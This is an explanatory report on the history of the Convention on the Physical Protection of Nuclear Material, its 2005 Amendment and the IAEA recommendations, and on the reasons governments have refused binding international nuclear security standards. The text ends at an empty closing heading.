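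Member states could discuss the first drafts of all four leading texts at the IAEA's *Technical Meeting on the Revision of Top Tier Nuclear Security Series Publications* in Vienna from 20 to 24 October 2025. Rostechnadzor (2025), the Russian nuclear regulator, reported more than 100 participants and said that the revised documents would go forward for approval in 2027. That probably refers to an intermediate step, since under the IAEA's schedule the guidance committee decides in June 2027 whether the drafts are ready for member states to comment on. Member states would then comment from July to October 2027, the Board would consider the Fundamentals in March 2029, and publication would follow in the second quarter of that year.

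The comment period will let every government formally press for its preferred wording on responsibility. Iran already told the Board on 8 September 2026 that responsibility for nuclear security "rests exclusively with each State", as its mission in Vienna recorded in *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026).

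## Which binding rules were proposed, and what did governments refuse?

Iran's 2026 statement repeated a position governments have defended since the 1970s. Over several rounds of negotiation, they accepted a legal duty to protect civilian nuclear material, first during international transport and, a generation later, within their own borders. They refused to make the IAEA's detailed recommendations compulsory, to report on how they protect the material, or to let outsiders judge that protection.

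### Recommendations before a treaty

Governments could have dealt with theft of nuclear material in the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. But its negotiators worried mainly about governments that might turn their own civilian material into bombs, and the treaty contains nothing on guards or fences. *Establishing International Standards for Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (Jenkins, 1998) quotes George Bunn, an American lawyer who took part in the negotiation, as saying that with later knowledge he would have urged requiring every party to set up a national system of physical protection.

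The subject went instead to the IAEA, which brought experts together to write standards on physical protection after governments had settled the safeguards rules for the NPT in 1972. *Raising International Standards for Protecting Nuclear Materials from Theft and Sabotage* (Bunn, 2000) describes the resulting recommendations, which became INFCIRC/225. The inspectors who verify compliance with the NPT's accounting rules received no instructions to look at walls, sensors or guards.

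Neither Bunn nor Jenkins mentions a proposal for a treaty in 1972, so governments had probably not yet refused anything stronger than recommendations. Because the recommendations were not binding, they could be broad, and they covered more than the Convention or its Amendment does. They applied to material in use, storage and transport, both within and between countries, and according to Jenkins they did not distinguish between civilian and military material.

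### A treaty for shipments

The United States also wanted obligations, and its draft of the Convention, which governments negotiated in the late 1970s, covered civilian material in domestic use, storage and transport as well as material crossing borders. Other governments would not accept the domestic part, though accounts differ on how firmly they opposed it. Bunn and Steinhausler write in their late 2001 article, *Guarding Nuclear Reactors and Material From Terrorists and Thieves*, that important potential parties objected to domestic requirements. According to Jenkins, the negotiators agreed that international transport mattered most at the time and that domestic rules could come later. Neither account names the objectors, and both come largely from American arms control lawyers writing about twenty years later.

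Jenkins, who worked at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, writes that the United States, for its part, objected to language that would have set standards for military material. The negotiators dealt with both disagreements in the preamble, the part of a treaty that gives its background and aims but creates no duties.

According to Bunn, the resulting treaty applied to only a small proportion of the world's weapons-usable material, and usually only briefly. It had no provision for inspections. Article 14 required each party to inform the IAEA of the laws it had passed to carry out the treaty, but Jenkins reports that most had not done so by 1998.

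Before the parties' review conference in 1992, some states discussed extending the Convention beyond international transport. Others disagreed, strengthening safeguards was then the higher priority, and governments did not agree on a stronger treaty. The conference asked the IAEA to check that the categories of material in its recommendations, INFCIRC/225, matched those in the Convention, and the agency issued Revision 3 a year later.

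### The American draft of 1998

After the Soviet Union broke up, thieves began to target nuclear material in its successor states. In 1993 two men entered a Russian submarine fuel store through an unprotected gate. One climbed through a hole in the inner fence, and they sawed off a padlock and took 4.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent. A treaty limited to civilian material would not have covered this naval fuel, but such thefts made the gap in the Convention harder to defend.

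In April 1998 the US government finished a review of the Convention and decided to seek a "substantial" expansion. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright wrote to other foreign ministers, and Washington sent them a draft. Bunn describes its main terms:

- The Convention would apply to civilian material in domestic use, storage and transport.
- Each party's measures "shall at a minimum provide protection comparable to the recommendations" in the current version of INFCIRC/225.
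- Later revisions of INFCIRC/225 would bind a party only when it accepted them.
- Each party would report to the IAEA on its physical protection at least every five years, and the parties would discuss these reports at review conferences, also every five years.

The draft did not require inspections or visits by foreign experts. A government could rely on its own secrecy laws to withhold details, and the treaty still did not cover military material.

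The proposed minimum was also less demanding than it sounds. Experts had already negotiated Revision 4 of INFCIRC/225, which the IAEA issued in 1999. It called the design basis threat an essential element of physical protection but left each state to evaluate the threat for itself, without specifying even a minimum threat for plutonium. It also dropped Revision 3's encouragement of armed guards. Where guards carried no weapons, it asked for compensating measures meant to ensure that an armed response force would arrive in time.

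In 1997, the US Department of Energy had set itself the much stricter goal of guarding weapons-usable material as closely as nuclear weapons. That standard requires a store with 2.5 kilograms of plutonium to withstand attackers who have guns, vehicles, possibly a helicopter, and the help of an insider. The American draft treaty would have allowed a government that judged it faced little threat to comply with far weaker defenses.

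Bunn, who favored binding rules, thought the United States should first accept Revision 4 as a minimum for its own material and correct any site that fell short. Some people at the Department of Energy expected this to be costly, though nobody had done a thorough survey.

Experts from about 40 countries met in Vienna in November 1999 to consider whether the Convention needed revision. The IAEA's staff gave them three reasons to revise it: reported trafficking in weapons-usable material, the privatization of nuclear power companies, and the growing stocks of civilian material as the United States and Russia dismantled weapons.

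Belgium, France, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom had already sent the meeting a note saying it was "inopportune" to discuss the case for revision at that point. They first asked for studies of how likely illicit trafficking was and what existing training and assistance had achieved. All five held significant amounts of civilian plutonium, to which new rules would have applied. The other experts accepted the request for studies.

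The United States then gave up much of its own draft, making what Bunn calls "major concessions". In a statement after the meeting, it still asked for the treaty to apply domestically, but it no longer sought mandatory acceptance of INFCIRC/225 and would accept wording such as "giving due consideration" to the recommendations. It also dropped the periodic reports and asked for some other way for parties to show they were observing the treaty.

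### What the experts accepted and what they ruled out

A smaller working group studied the question until January 2001, and the full meeting adopted its final report in May. Bunn and Steinhausler give three arguments that persuaded the working group to support domestic coverage. First, all the material in the trafficking cases known to the IAEA seemed to have come from domestic use, storage or transport. Second, the amount of civilian material under safeguards had grown sixfold since the late 1970s. Third, experts from developing countries said that they had trouble getting their legislatures to pass laws and provide money for physical protection because no treaty required it.

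The IAEA's *Measures to Improve the Security of Nuclear Materials and Other Radioactive Materials* (2001) contains the key passage of the final report. The experts recommended a "well defined amendment" that would extend the Convention to domestic material and to sabotage. It would also affirm national responsibility and the protection of confidential information, and include a set of objectives and principles. They then listed five subjects that the amendment "should clearly exclude". Governments kept to all five exclusions when they adopted the Amendment four years later:

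| Excluded in May 2001 | Position under the Amendment of 2005 |
|---|---|
| Reports to the international community on implementation | Parties inform the IAEA only of their laws and regulations, as the 1980 text already required |
| Peer review | No provision |
| Mandatory use of INFCIRC/225, whether by direct reference or through "due consideration" | The preamble notes that international recommendations "can provide guidance" |
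| Mandatory international oversight | No provision |
| Military material and facilities | Outside the treaty; the preamble leaves their protection to the state that has them |

In the third exclusion, the experts rejected both the American draft and "due consideration", the weaker wording that Washington had offered as a compromise eighteen months earlier. According to Bunn and Steinhausler, the experts also opposed any provision that would let the parties raise the standards later without another full amendment.

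The experts' reasons for drawing the limits so tightly are uncertain. Bunn and Steinhausler report that US experts supported some form of verification but could not overcome the opposition. They offer three guesses about the opponents' motives: nuclear industries in developed countries did not want the expense, some European governments could not believe that material stolen in the Congo or Colombia threatened them, and China and Russia feared inspections or a duty to report to other countries. The five European governments had given a different reason in 1999, the lack of evidence that revision was needed.

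ASNO's *Annual Report 2000-2001* (2001), by the Australian safeguards office, which took part throughout, makes plainer than the final report does that after eighteen months the experts had reached no consensus that the Convention should be revised at all. Some remained unconvinced, but none was willing to drop the matter, so they recommended drafting an amendment as the next step. The exclusions assured the doubters in advance that the draft would not contain what they disliked most, which may be why they accepted that step.

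The principles in the recommended amendment came from INFCIRC/225. In June 2000 members of the working group suggested extracting the document's fundamental ideas from the detail. IAEA staff and experts from some member states did this, producing the twelve Fundamental Principles. They cover the state's responsibility, including during international transport, a legal framework, a competent authority, the duties of license holders, security culture, the threat, the graded approach, several layers of defense, quality assurance, contingency plans and confidentiality. They leave out detailed recommendations, such as how to build a vault or how many exits it should have. This allowed governments to give treaty status to the ideas behind INFCIRC/225 while keeping the measures themselves voluntary.

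The IAEA's Board of Governors discussed the experts' recommendations on 11 September 2001. Several members supported revising the Convention, one stressed what the amendment should include and exclude, and others wanted more study before any conclusion. The Board welcomed the plan to draft an amendment and endorsed the Fundamental Principles, on the understanding that the Principles replaced neither the Convention nor INFCIRC/225. Later that month the IAEA's General Conference passed a resolution that "encourages" states to apply them.

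### A stalled draft

Even after the attacks, agreement did not come quickly. Delegations from 43 countries and Euratom met in Vienna in December 2001 to write the amendment but left on 7 December without a text. Wagner's news report in *Arms Control Today*, *IAEA Physical Protection Meeting Stalls*, quotes conflicting explanations. An expert familiar with the talks said some Euratom members were reluctant, chiefly Belgium and to a lesser degree France and the United Kingdom. Bunn attributed this to Euratom's history of antagonism toward the IAEA and to fear of expensive and needlessly strict measures. He added that Russia and China had been unenthusiastic in the past but willing to hide behind Euratom's opposition.

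A European official rejected this account, telling Wagner that Belgium had proposed a specific text and that the British delegation had made it very clear that it favored revision. Both versions may be partly true, because a government can propose a text to keep the result narrow. But the critic and the official are both anonymous, and Bunn was an American advocate of stronger rules.

The drafting group met six times. In September 2004 the European Commission received a revised proposal, which it described as a "consensual" text (European Commission, 2005). The main change was to move the Fundamental Principles from an annex into the body of the treaty. The Commission expected that a majority of the Convention's parties would soon ask for a conference to consider the proposal, as the treaty required.

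Meanwhile, governments were negotiating a related treaty at the United Nations. Russia had proposed a convention against nuclear terrorism in 1996, and its draft would have obliged parties to take "all necessary" measures for the physical protection of nuclear material, installations and devices. Jenkins points out that this included material for military purposes. A working group soon weakened the duty, so that parties would only have to "make every effort to adopt appropriate measures", taking into account relevant IAEA recommendations. Governments adopted the treaty with that wording in 2005.

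In New York, governments accepted roughly the kind of reference to the IAEA's recommendations that the experts in Vienna had excluded. They probably found it easier to accept there because the duty attached to it only required them to try.

### The conference of July 2005

According to the IAEA, 88 of the Convention's parties and Euratom took part in the conference on the Amendment, which opened in Vienna on 4 July 2005. The IAEA's *Summary Record of the First Meeting* (2005) shows that nobody commented when the main committee reached the paragraphs of Article 2A that require a protection regime for domestic material, a rule governments had rejected in the 1970s. Japan asked to move the Fundamental Principles back into an annex. The chair replied that the drafting group had agreed on their place after considerable discussion, and Japan did not insist.

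The next day, delegates debated the words "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", according to the IAEA's *Summary Record of the Third Meeting* (2005). Argentina had proposed changing the sentence introducing the principles because it saw a clear difference between a legal norm and a legal principle. Belgium sympathized with Argentina's concern but disliked the phrase's "watering-down effect". Canada would have been happy to see the phrase deleted and wanted no further weakening. The Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Germany, Switzerland, Israel and South Korea supported Canada. Algeria disagreed, arguing that the treaty should not be too difficult for states to implement.

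Argentina withdrew its proposal, and the phrase stayed. None of the phrase's critics formally tried to remove it in that discussion, perhaps because reopening one part of the compromise would have invited others to reopen the rest. Belgium, Germany and the United Kingdom were among the five governments that said in 1999 that it was the wrong time for a revision. By 2005 they supported firmer wording, so the early accounts of European obstruction do not describe their later position well.

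Delegations argued for much longer about armed forces. The draft excluded certain activities of armed forces from the treaty, which Brazil called a loophole. Mexico wanted the Amendment to state that a peacetime attack on a civilian nuclear facility violates international law. Argentina proposed reducing the uncertainty by borrowing a definition of "military forces of a State" from other terrorism treaties, and many delegations agreed.

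Russia did not accept the definition because it did not fit the interior ministry troops who guarded Russian nuclear facilities, the chair explained. In the IAEA's *Summary Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2005), the American delegate, who had earlier supported the definition, argued that it would not be helpful to produce a treaty that Russia could not ratify. The committee left the definition out and recorded the disagreement, according to the IAEA's *Summary Record of the Fifth Meeting* (2005). The conference's rules allowed it to settle such points by vote, but a government that lost the vote could stay out of the treaty, and a treaty without Russia would not have covered one of the world's largest stocks of nuclear material.

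The conference also did not adopt a proposal from Paraguay on radioactive sources, which the Convention does not cover. Pakistan and Armenia thought the change too substantial, and the vice-chair considered it outside the conference's purview. The IAEA's *Summary Record of the Second Meeting* (2005) shows that Paraguay withdrew the proposal and offered to help develop a separate binding treaty. Luxembourg remarked that terrorists were more likely to use a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, than a nuclear weapon. Russia had misgivings even about noting Paraguay's concerns in the record. Radioactive sources remained under a voluntary code of conduct.

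Delegates adopted the Amendment by consensus on 8 July, the day after the terrorist bombings of the London transport system. The IAEA's *Summary Record of the 2nd Meeting* (2005) records the statements that followed. Pakistan joined the consensus on the understanding that responsibility for a physical protection regime rested "entirely" with the state concerned. The British delegate, speaking for the European Union, said that its members "had long spearheaded" the effort to strengthen the Convention. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 1999 note, although it fits the positions several members took at the conference.

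### What the Amendment obliges

The four paragraphs of Article 2A in the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2006) contain most of the new duties on domestic protection.

Paragraph 1 requires each party to have an appropriate physical protection regime for the civilian nuclear material and facilities under its jurisdiction. The regime must aim to prevent theft, to find and recover missing material quickly, to prevent sabotage, and to limit the radiation released if sabotage succeeds. To support the regime, paragraph 2 requires a legislative and regulatory framework, an authority responsible for carrying it out, and any other appropriate measures that are necessary. Paragraph 3 contains the qualified duty to apply the Fundamental Principles. Paragraph 4 lets a state exempt material that it reasonably decides does not need such a regime, given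 the material's nature and quantity and the likely consequences of an attack. The chair's example at the conference was a few milligrams of uranium in a solution.

The qualifying phrase therefore limits only the third paragraph, but some of the principles repeat duties from the first two paragraphs. When Romania pointed out this overlap at the conference, the chair answered that a substantive provision prevails over any principle that repeats it.

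A party that has a research reactor but no law on physical protection violates paragraph 2, and it cannot plead that passing a law was impracticable. If it has a law but never inspects the reactor, the government can at least argue that it has too few trained people, because inspection appears in Principle C, which comes under paragraph 3. Other parties might answer that one visit a year is practicable anywhere, but no standing body under the treaty has the task of deciding between them.

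The Convention lets parties pursue such a dispute through consultation and then through arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of arbitration and the Court when it joins. A party making a complaint would also need evidence, and the Amendment gives it no right to obtain any.

The unqualified duties also leave room for judgment, since a regime need only be "appropriate" and each state evaluates its own threat. A party can break the Amendment by having no law, no authority or no real protection, but it would be much harder to show that a party had broken it by having too few guards. The American draft of 1998 would have given other governments more definite criteria for judging a party's protection, because INFCIRC/225 at least describes the areas, barriers and access controls that each category of material needs.

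### Eleven years of ratification

The Amendment could enter into force only after two thirds of the Convention's parties ratified it, which took almost eleven years from its adoption. The IAEA's legal director explained that delegates who signed the conference's Final Act had only confirmed the wording. Until the Amendment took effect, parties that had ratified it could apply the new rules at home but could not hold anyone else to them.

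Some governments that praised the Amendment in 2005 were slow to ratify it. The European Union promised that its members would start work immediately. The United Kingdom had still not ratified it four years later, when the government laid the text before Parliament, according to the cover of the UK Government's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2009). The United States, which had wanted domestic coverage since the 1970s, ratified only in July 2015.

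The delay was partly because many states first had to pass new laws, for example to make sabotage of a nuclear facility a crime as the treaty defines it. The Amendment also needed ratification by two thirds of the Convention's parties, and that number rose as more countries joined. In late 2001 the Convention had 69 parties, so 46 ratifications would have been enough. By 2016 it had more than 150, and the Amendment needed over a hundred. Each country that joined the Convention without accepting the Amendment further delayed its entry into force.

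The IAEA issued Revision 5 of its recommendations, INFCIRC/225, in 2011, five years before the Amendment took effect. Governments that preferred guidance could cite this as an advantage, since experts can revise a recommendation in a few years without parliamentary approval.

### The 2015 draft convention

While the Amendment was pending, some specialists outside government concluded that it would not be enough. The Nuclear Security Summits, which national leaders began holding in 2010, had raised hopes for something more ambitious. After the first two summits, the Nuclear Security Governance Experts Group reviewed the existing arrangements in a report, *Improving Nuclear Security Regime Cohesion*. The group found that nuclear security lagged behind safety, safeguards and arms control, and that it still relied almost entirely on national systems. In 2015 the group published a draft of a new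 international convention on nuclear security, designed as a framework treaty, which sets out general commitments and lets the parties add to them later.

No government took the draft into negotiations. The reasons can only be inferred, but the timing was poor. In 2015 the Amendment was close to the number of ratifications it needed, and governments that supported binding rules had good reason to finish that work first. Jenkins had foreseen the difficulty in 1998, when she considered a separate convention as one way to make INFCIRC/225 binding. She asked why states would want a new treaty while they were negotiating one at the United Nations and might still amend the Convention, and judged its prospects uncertain.

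The summits also ended in early 2016, and Russia did not attend the last one. A new treaty would have needed high-level sponsors and would have had to win over states that had ruled out reporting and peer review in 2001. Little had happened since to suggest that those states had changed their minds.

The Amendment took effect in May 2016, giving advocates of stronger rules another way to pursue them. NTI (2021), a discussion paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, describes a debate among experts and governments over what should replace the summits. Several experts proposed using the review conferences provided for in Article 16 of the Convention. Neakrase, in *Strengthening Nuclear Security with a Sustainable CPPNM Regime*, notes that Article 16 required the IAEA to convene one five years after the Amendment took effect. Later conferences take place only if a majority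 of the parties asks for them, at intervals of at least five years.

The parties held the first of these conferences in Vienna in 2022. The United States had proposed regular review conferences in 1998 so that governments could discuss one another's reports. In 2022 the parties could examine how the treaty was working and whether it was still adequate, but none had to report on its own protection measures.

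## Why did governments insist that nuclear security stay national?

The negotiating records show what governments refused more clearly than why they refused it. When governments explain themselves, they usually begin by saying that responsibility for nuclear security within a state "rests entirely with that State". The G-77 and China (2025), a coalition of developing countries, repeated this wording in April 2025 when commenting on the IAEA's next security plan. The IAEA put it near the start of its security report that July, and the UN General Assembly used it in resolution 79/55, on radioactive sources.

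Wealthy countries have used similar language. At a 1996 summit in Moscow, the G-8 countries affirmed "the fundamental responsibility of nations" to secure all nuclear material in their possession (quoted in Bunn, Steinhausler and Zaitseva, 2001, *Strengthening Nuclear Security Against Terrorists and Thieves Through Better Training*).

The principle that each state is responsible for its own nuclear security does not by itself explain why governments refused international security standards. In March 2026 the G-77 and China (2026) told the IAEA's Board of Governors that responsibility for nuclear safety also "rests entirely" with each state, yet governments have approved international safety standards and negotiated four safety conventions.

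### Secrecy

Knowing where the sensors are and how long the response force takes to arrive would help someone plan a raid on a plutonium store. Nilsson (2025), who directed the IAEA's nuclear security office from 2002 to 2011, writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* that the technical features of a site's protection must stay confidential, although some people will need to know part of them. IAEA member states stressed the "essential importance" of confidentiality in the General Conference's September 2024 resolution on nuclear security.

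The worry is greatest when an international body collects the information. A frank report on how well a country meets a standard would list the weaknesses the country had not yet fixed, and an office holding such reports from a hundred countries would attract spies. Iran's mission in Vienna told the Board in September 2026 that breaches of confidentiality had already exposed sensitive information, which others used to help sabotage nuclear facilities under safeguards. Iran identified neither the leak nor the facilities, so outsiders cannot check the claim, but governments that believe the claim are unlikely to volunteer more information.

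But a binding rule need not contain the site details that secrecy protects. INFCIRC/225 has been public since 1975. American regulations even outlined the kind of attack that a store of nuclear weapons had to withstand, and Bunn described it in a journal article. He also noted that some states insisted on classifying most information about physical protection, while others had described much of their own at conferences. He proposed a voluntary annual questionnaire, based on the IAEA's recommendations, so that states' answers could be compared. The American draft treaty of 1998 had also allowed for secrecy.

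So a government has good reason to withhold floor plans and response times, and some reason to be wary of detailed reports, but much less reason to reject a minimum standard whose text is already public. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether a country is hiding strong protection or weak protection.

### Threats that differ from country to country

A country with an armed insurgency near its reactor needs more guards than a peaceful one. A single worldwide standard could be too weak for the first country or wasteful for the second. The Amendment reflects this reasoning: each state should base protection on its own evaluation of the threat. Nilsson attributes the treaty's flexible wording partly to local variations in threat.

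The best evidence of how much practice varied is a comparison of 19 countries that Bunn published in 2000. It relied on accounts that experts from those countries gave at two conferences in 1997, one at Stanford University and one at the IAEA. It covered the threats the experts perceived, the guards and equipment in use, and each country's laws, inspections and tests. The experts had no standard questionnaire, so they did not all cover the same subjects.

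| Subject | Countries, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Perceived a threat from terrorists trying to acquire material | 10 |
| Perceived a threat from ordinary theft | 5 |
| Perceived a threat from sabotage | 5 |
| Gave no information on threats | 7 |
| Reported requiring vehicle barriers to protect weapons-usable material | 4 (Czech Republic, Germany, Japan, United States) |
| Reported requiring unannounced inspections or tests by outsiders | 2 (France, United States) |
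| Reported periodic routine inspections | 10 |
| Reported reviews by experts from other countries | 4 |
| No information on inspections or tests | 7 |

Only Russia and the United States reported all three kinds of threat. Bunn attributed the differences in practice partly to the lack of enforced international standards, but also to how countries saw the threat, what they could afford, how their laws worked and what their cultures accepted.

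A defender of national responsibility could point to Japan. One Japanese expert told the IAEA conference that a homogeneous population, economic stability, capable police and a system of family registers helped keep crime low. Another said at Stanford that Japan had adopted no specific measures against insiders. If Japanese society did restrain insiders, precautions designed for Russia would have been partly unnecessary in Japan.

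Russia's experience suggests otherwise. In 1995 its nuclear regulator studied the known thefts from facilities it oversaw and found that insiders had taken part in every one. Neither the physical protection nor the accounting systems had detected any of them. Soviet security had also relied on controls in the wider society, such as secret police monitoring of contacts with foreigners, and it weakened when that society changed. Japan also had a warning in 1995, when Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that had tried to obtain nuclear weapons or material abroad, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. By 1999 the expert who had spoken at Stanford thought Revision 4 of INFCIRC/225 could lead Japan to change its standards, because the revision recommended design basis threats and regular exercises.

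The figures on vehicle barriers also look more like weakness than sensible variation, since a truck bomb does the same damage in any country. In 1993 a man drove a station wagon through a fence and a roll-up door at the Three Mile Island plant and got 63 feet into a turbine building, according to Bunn and colleagues. He had no explosives. New American rules on barriers took effect the following year. Some of the 15 countries that did not report a barrier requirement may have had one and left it out of their accounts. But a country with no barriers was exposed to a truck bomb if its threat assessment was wrong.

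The missing answers make the survey limited evidence for either side. Of the 12 countries that gave information on threats, 10 named terrorists, so perceptions of that danger may have varied less than the full table suggests. It is unclear whether the seven countries that gave no information saw no threat, considered the subject secret or had never assessed it. The survey shows that practice differed for reasons a treaty would have to allow for. Those reasons justify different levels of protection above a common minimum, but they are a weak argument for having no minimum.

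### Police, guns and background checks

Physical protection can involve shooting, and a rule requiring armed guards would help decide who may carry weapons at a private company's plant. Checks on employees depend on police and intelligence files that governments do not open to foreigners. *Global Lockdown* (Turpen 2010), a Stanley Foundation policy paper, calls nuclear security "a closely held issue of national sovereignty". Sovereignty had come up at the 2005 conference, when Russia objected to a definition that did not fit its interior ministry troops.

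Security practices also differed widely between countries. According to Bunn, Britain and Japan were both averse to armed guards on site, even where weapons-usable material was present, though Britain kept armed response forces nearby. Germany checked the criminal and other records of prospective employees but did not question their neighbors. In Japan, employers did the checking, and managers relied on colleagues in large shared offices to watch one another. Investigators in the United States questioned neighbors, associates and banks. A treaty that imposed the American method would probably have conflicted with privacy law or met public resistance elsewhere.

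But a treaty can require a result and let each state choose the method. Britain's arrangement was the kind Revision 4 recommended for sites with unarmed guards. Governments had already accepted binding rules on guards and vetting for international shipments, in Annex I of the 1980 Convention, without giving up control of their police.

Attitudes can also change. Japan first posted armed guards at its nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 2001. A state's control over force is therefore a sound objection to detailed rules, such as a required number of armed guards, but a much weaker objection to a general duty.

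### Cost to operators

An operator pays for guards every day against an attack that may never come, and much of the harm from a theft would fall on people far away. A power company that competes with foreign suppliers has reason to resist expenses its rivals can avoid, and a research reactor may earn almost nothing. Bunn and colleagues cite IAEA figures from August 2000 showing more than 2,772 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 170 operating research reactors in 43 countries. The agency estimated that 28 developing countries had research reactors that used this uranium.

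Governments with urgent problems at home find it hard to justify spending money on nuclear security. Turpen writes that most states saw nuclear terrorism as a remote threat, and that many wondered why they should divert resources to preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

It is harder to show that cost drove the refusals. Bunn and Steinhausler were guessing when they named expense as a motive, and the five reluctant European governments did not include cost among the subjects they wanted studied in 1999. Experts from developing countries even saw a binding rule as a way to get money.

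Bunn reports that smaller countries that accepted an IAEA review usually received financial help from European Union members, Japan or the United States for the improvements they agreed to make. A common minimum for all operators would also put careful companies at less of a disadvantage for spending more on security. But neither would help a poor country pay its guards if the aid ended once the fences were built.

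### Military material

The Convention and its Amendment do not cover plutonium in weapons or weapons reserves. In the late 1990s, according to figures Bunn cites, the world had about 250,000 kilograms of this military plutonium and over 180,000 kilograms of separated civilian plutonium. The United States opposed standards for military material in the 1970s, and in 2024 the General Conference still referred to the agency's central role in helping states secure "civilian" material.

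Nuclear-armed states have a serious argument for this exemption. Details of where weapons material is kept, how much there is and how it is guarded reveal a lot about an arsenal and where an enemy might strike it. These states also have strong reasons of their own to protect their warheads.

Military material can be stolen too, however, as uranium was from the Russian submarine fuel store in 1993. Bunn notes that in both Russia and the United States, the defense or atomic energy ministry often inspected its own material, so even the domestic check was not always independent. The measures for protecting military and civilian material are also largely the same. The IAEA's web page *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* describes the 1977 recommendations as covering material "whether peaceful or military", a scope that governments could accept in advice but not in a treaty.

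The exemption explains why the treaties omit weapons material, but not why a reactor owned by an electricity company should not be subject to binding standards. The exemption's main effect on civilian security was probably political, because nuclear-armed states were asking others to accept duties that would not apply to much of their own plutonium.

### Peaceful uses and disarmament

Many developing countries suspect that security rules will become a barrier to nuclear power, controlled by the countries that already have it. In June 2026, the G-77 and China (2026) told the Board that nuclear power remained an important option for developing countries with growing energy needs. Three months later, Iran said that security considerations for new technologies, including small modular reactors, must not impose "preconditions" on the right to peaceful nuclear energy. In 2010, Turpen had found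 that some states thought American work on nuclear security was "a ploy to curtail others' civil nuclear ambitions".

Governments have long written this concern into their agreements. The preamble to the 1980 *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* opens by recognizing the right of all states to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. In its 2024 resolution, the IAEA General Conference called on all states to ensure that security measures do not hamper peaceful nuclear cooperation.

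The suspicion has some basis, because the United States already makes protection comparable to INFCIRC/225 a condition of its nuclear exports. If the recommendations became law, a supplier could cite a small shortcoming as legal grounds to refuse a sale. The countries with the most nuclear experience would also have the most influence over the wording.

Still, neither Iran's statement nor the 2024 resolution names a project that a security rule has stopped. A common standard might even help buyers, because a country that could show it met the standard would have a stronger case against a supplier that turned it down for political reasons.

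Critics who want disarmament object that rules against nuclear terrorism deal with the smaller danger and leave nuclear arsenals alone. Bunn reports that some developing countries opposed a convention against nuclear terrorism unless it also prohibited states from using nuclear weapons. In late 1999 the official trying to resolve the dispute called the task "enormous", though governments adopted the treaty in 2005. According to Turpen, critics of Resolution 1540 similarly pointed to Article VI of the NPT, which commits its parties to pursue disarmament, but their objections were weakening by 2010.

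The General Conference has since acknowledged the grievance in the preambles to its resolutions. The 2015 resolution called further progress on disarmament "urgently needed", and the 2024 resolution called it "critically needed". Neither phrase requires nuclear-armed states to give up any warheads. The complaint about unequal duties is fair, but it is a poor reason to leave a research reactor badly guarded, because delaying better security does not help the people a theft would endanger.

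### The interest of other states

Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, set out the main counterargument in his preface to the 1993 revision of INFCIRC/225. He wrote that responsibility for physical protection rests entirely with each government, but that whether a government fulfills it is "not a matter of indifference to other States". In Arms Control Today's *Enforcing International Standards*, Bunn took this to imply that Blix would have preferred binding standards. He may have, but in that sentence he credited other states only with an interest, not with a right to act on it. The agency kept the line in the preface to Revision 4. An article in volume 39 of the IAEA Bulletin likewise said the international community has a "legitimate interest" in how states carry out their duties.

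That interest exists because nuclear material stolen in one country can be used in another. In 1998 police in Italy arrested members of a smuggling ring who had uranium stolen years earlier from a research reactor in the Congo. The uranium was enriched to 19.9 percent, just short of highly enriched.

Bunn and colleagues also estimated the harm that the theft of better material could cause. In their scenario, terrorists drive a bomb made from 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to the World Trade Center during business hours. The explosion would equal about 15,000 tons of TNT and might kill roughly 140,000 people immediately. The estimate is rough because they extrapolated it from Hiroshima. Even with a much lower death toll, the harm would far outweigh the money that the country that lost the uranium had saved on guards.

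The counterargument is strongest against purely national threat assessments. A government that ignores the danger to other countries will spend too little on security. Bunn asked what the Amendment requires of a party that does not feel threatened by terrorists or thieves. Such a party still has the treaty's basic duties, but it can set its design basis threat very low.

A defender of national responsibility could reply that other states can pursue their interest through advice, money and diplomatic pressure. These help a government that wants to improve, but they are less effective against one that is content with weak protection and keeps the details secret.

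### Where governments stand now

Recent texts show little movement toward binding standards. The IAEA General Conference's 2022 resolution on nuclear security again placed responsibility entirely with the state. It passed by 62 votes to none with 29 abstentions, though the count does not show why those states abstained.

The 2024 resolution contains the formula twice. It also describes joining international security instruments as "a voluntary and sovereign decision of a State", and encourages countries to use the Nuclear Security Series "at their national discretion". The General Conference also called on all members to maintain "highly effective" security and encouraged more of them to join the Amendment, but it did not call for binding standards.

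Developing countries want a capable IAEA that advises governments and takes its priorities from them. The 2024 resolution recalls that the 2012 summit of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states outside the major power blocs, reaffirmed the agency's central role in writing guidance and helping states that request it. In 2025, the G-77 and China acknowledged that the agency's staff had an important role in preparing the security plan, but wanted member states to drive the consultations.

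The United States had proposed a binding minimum in 1998, but Turpen reports that before the first Nuclear Security Summit in 2010, senior American officials said other countries did not want a new regime on the security of nuclear material.

Governments have found it harder to agree even on general political statements. The IAEA's conferences on nuclear security in 2013, 2016 and 2020 all produced ministerial declarations. In 2020, ministers committed to addressing existing and emerging threats and highlighted the IAEA's central role in coordinating cooperation, according to HSToday's *Countries Commit to Strengthening Nuclear Security Amid Concerns About Global Threats*. The 2024 conference ended without an agreed declaration. Its two co-presidents issued a statement under their own responsibility, and later that year the General Conference passed a resolution saying it looked forward to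 a consensus text next time. The resolution does not identify which governments prevented one in 2024.

Military attacks on nuclear facilities have since made the debate more bitter. The documents from the IAEA General Conference of September 2025 include a new resolution on nuclear security. At the same session, Iran, Russia and China withdrew a separate draft under American pressure, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions*.

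In *H.E. Ambassador Li Song's Statement under the agenda item 5(f) on Iran*, China's ambassador, Li (2026), told the Board that the United States and Israel had twice struck Iranian facilities under safeguards since June 2025, and that China had joined Russia and Iran in a common statement. In September 2026 Iran asked the Board what meaning nuclear security could have if nobody acted against such attacks. A government whose facilities have been bombed is unlikely to send details of its defenses to an organization whose members include the countries that bombed them.

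### Which reasons have the best support?

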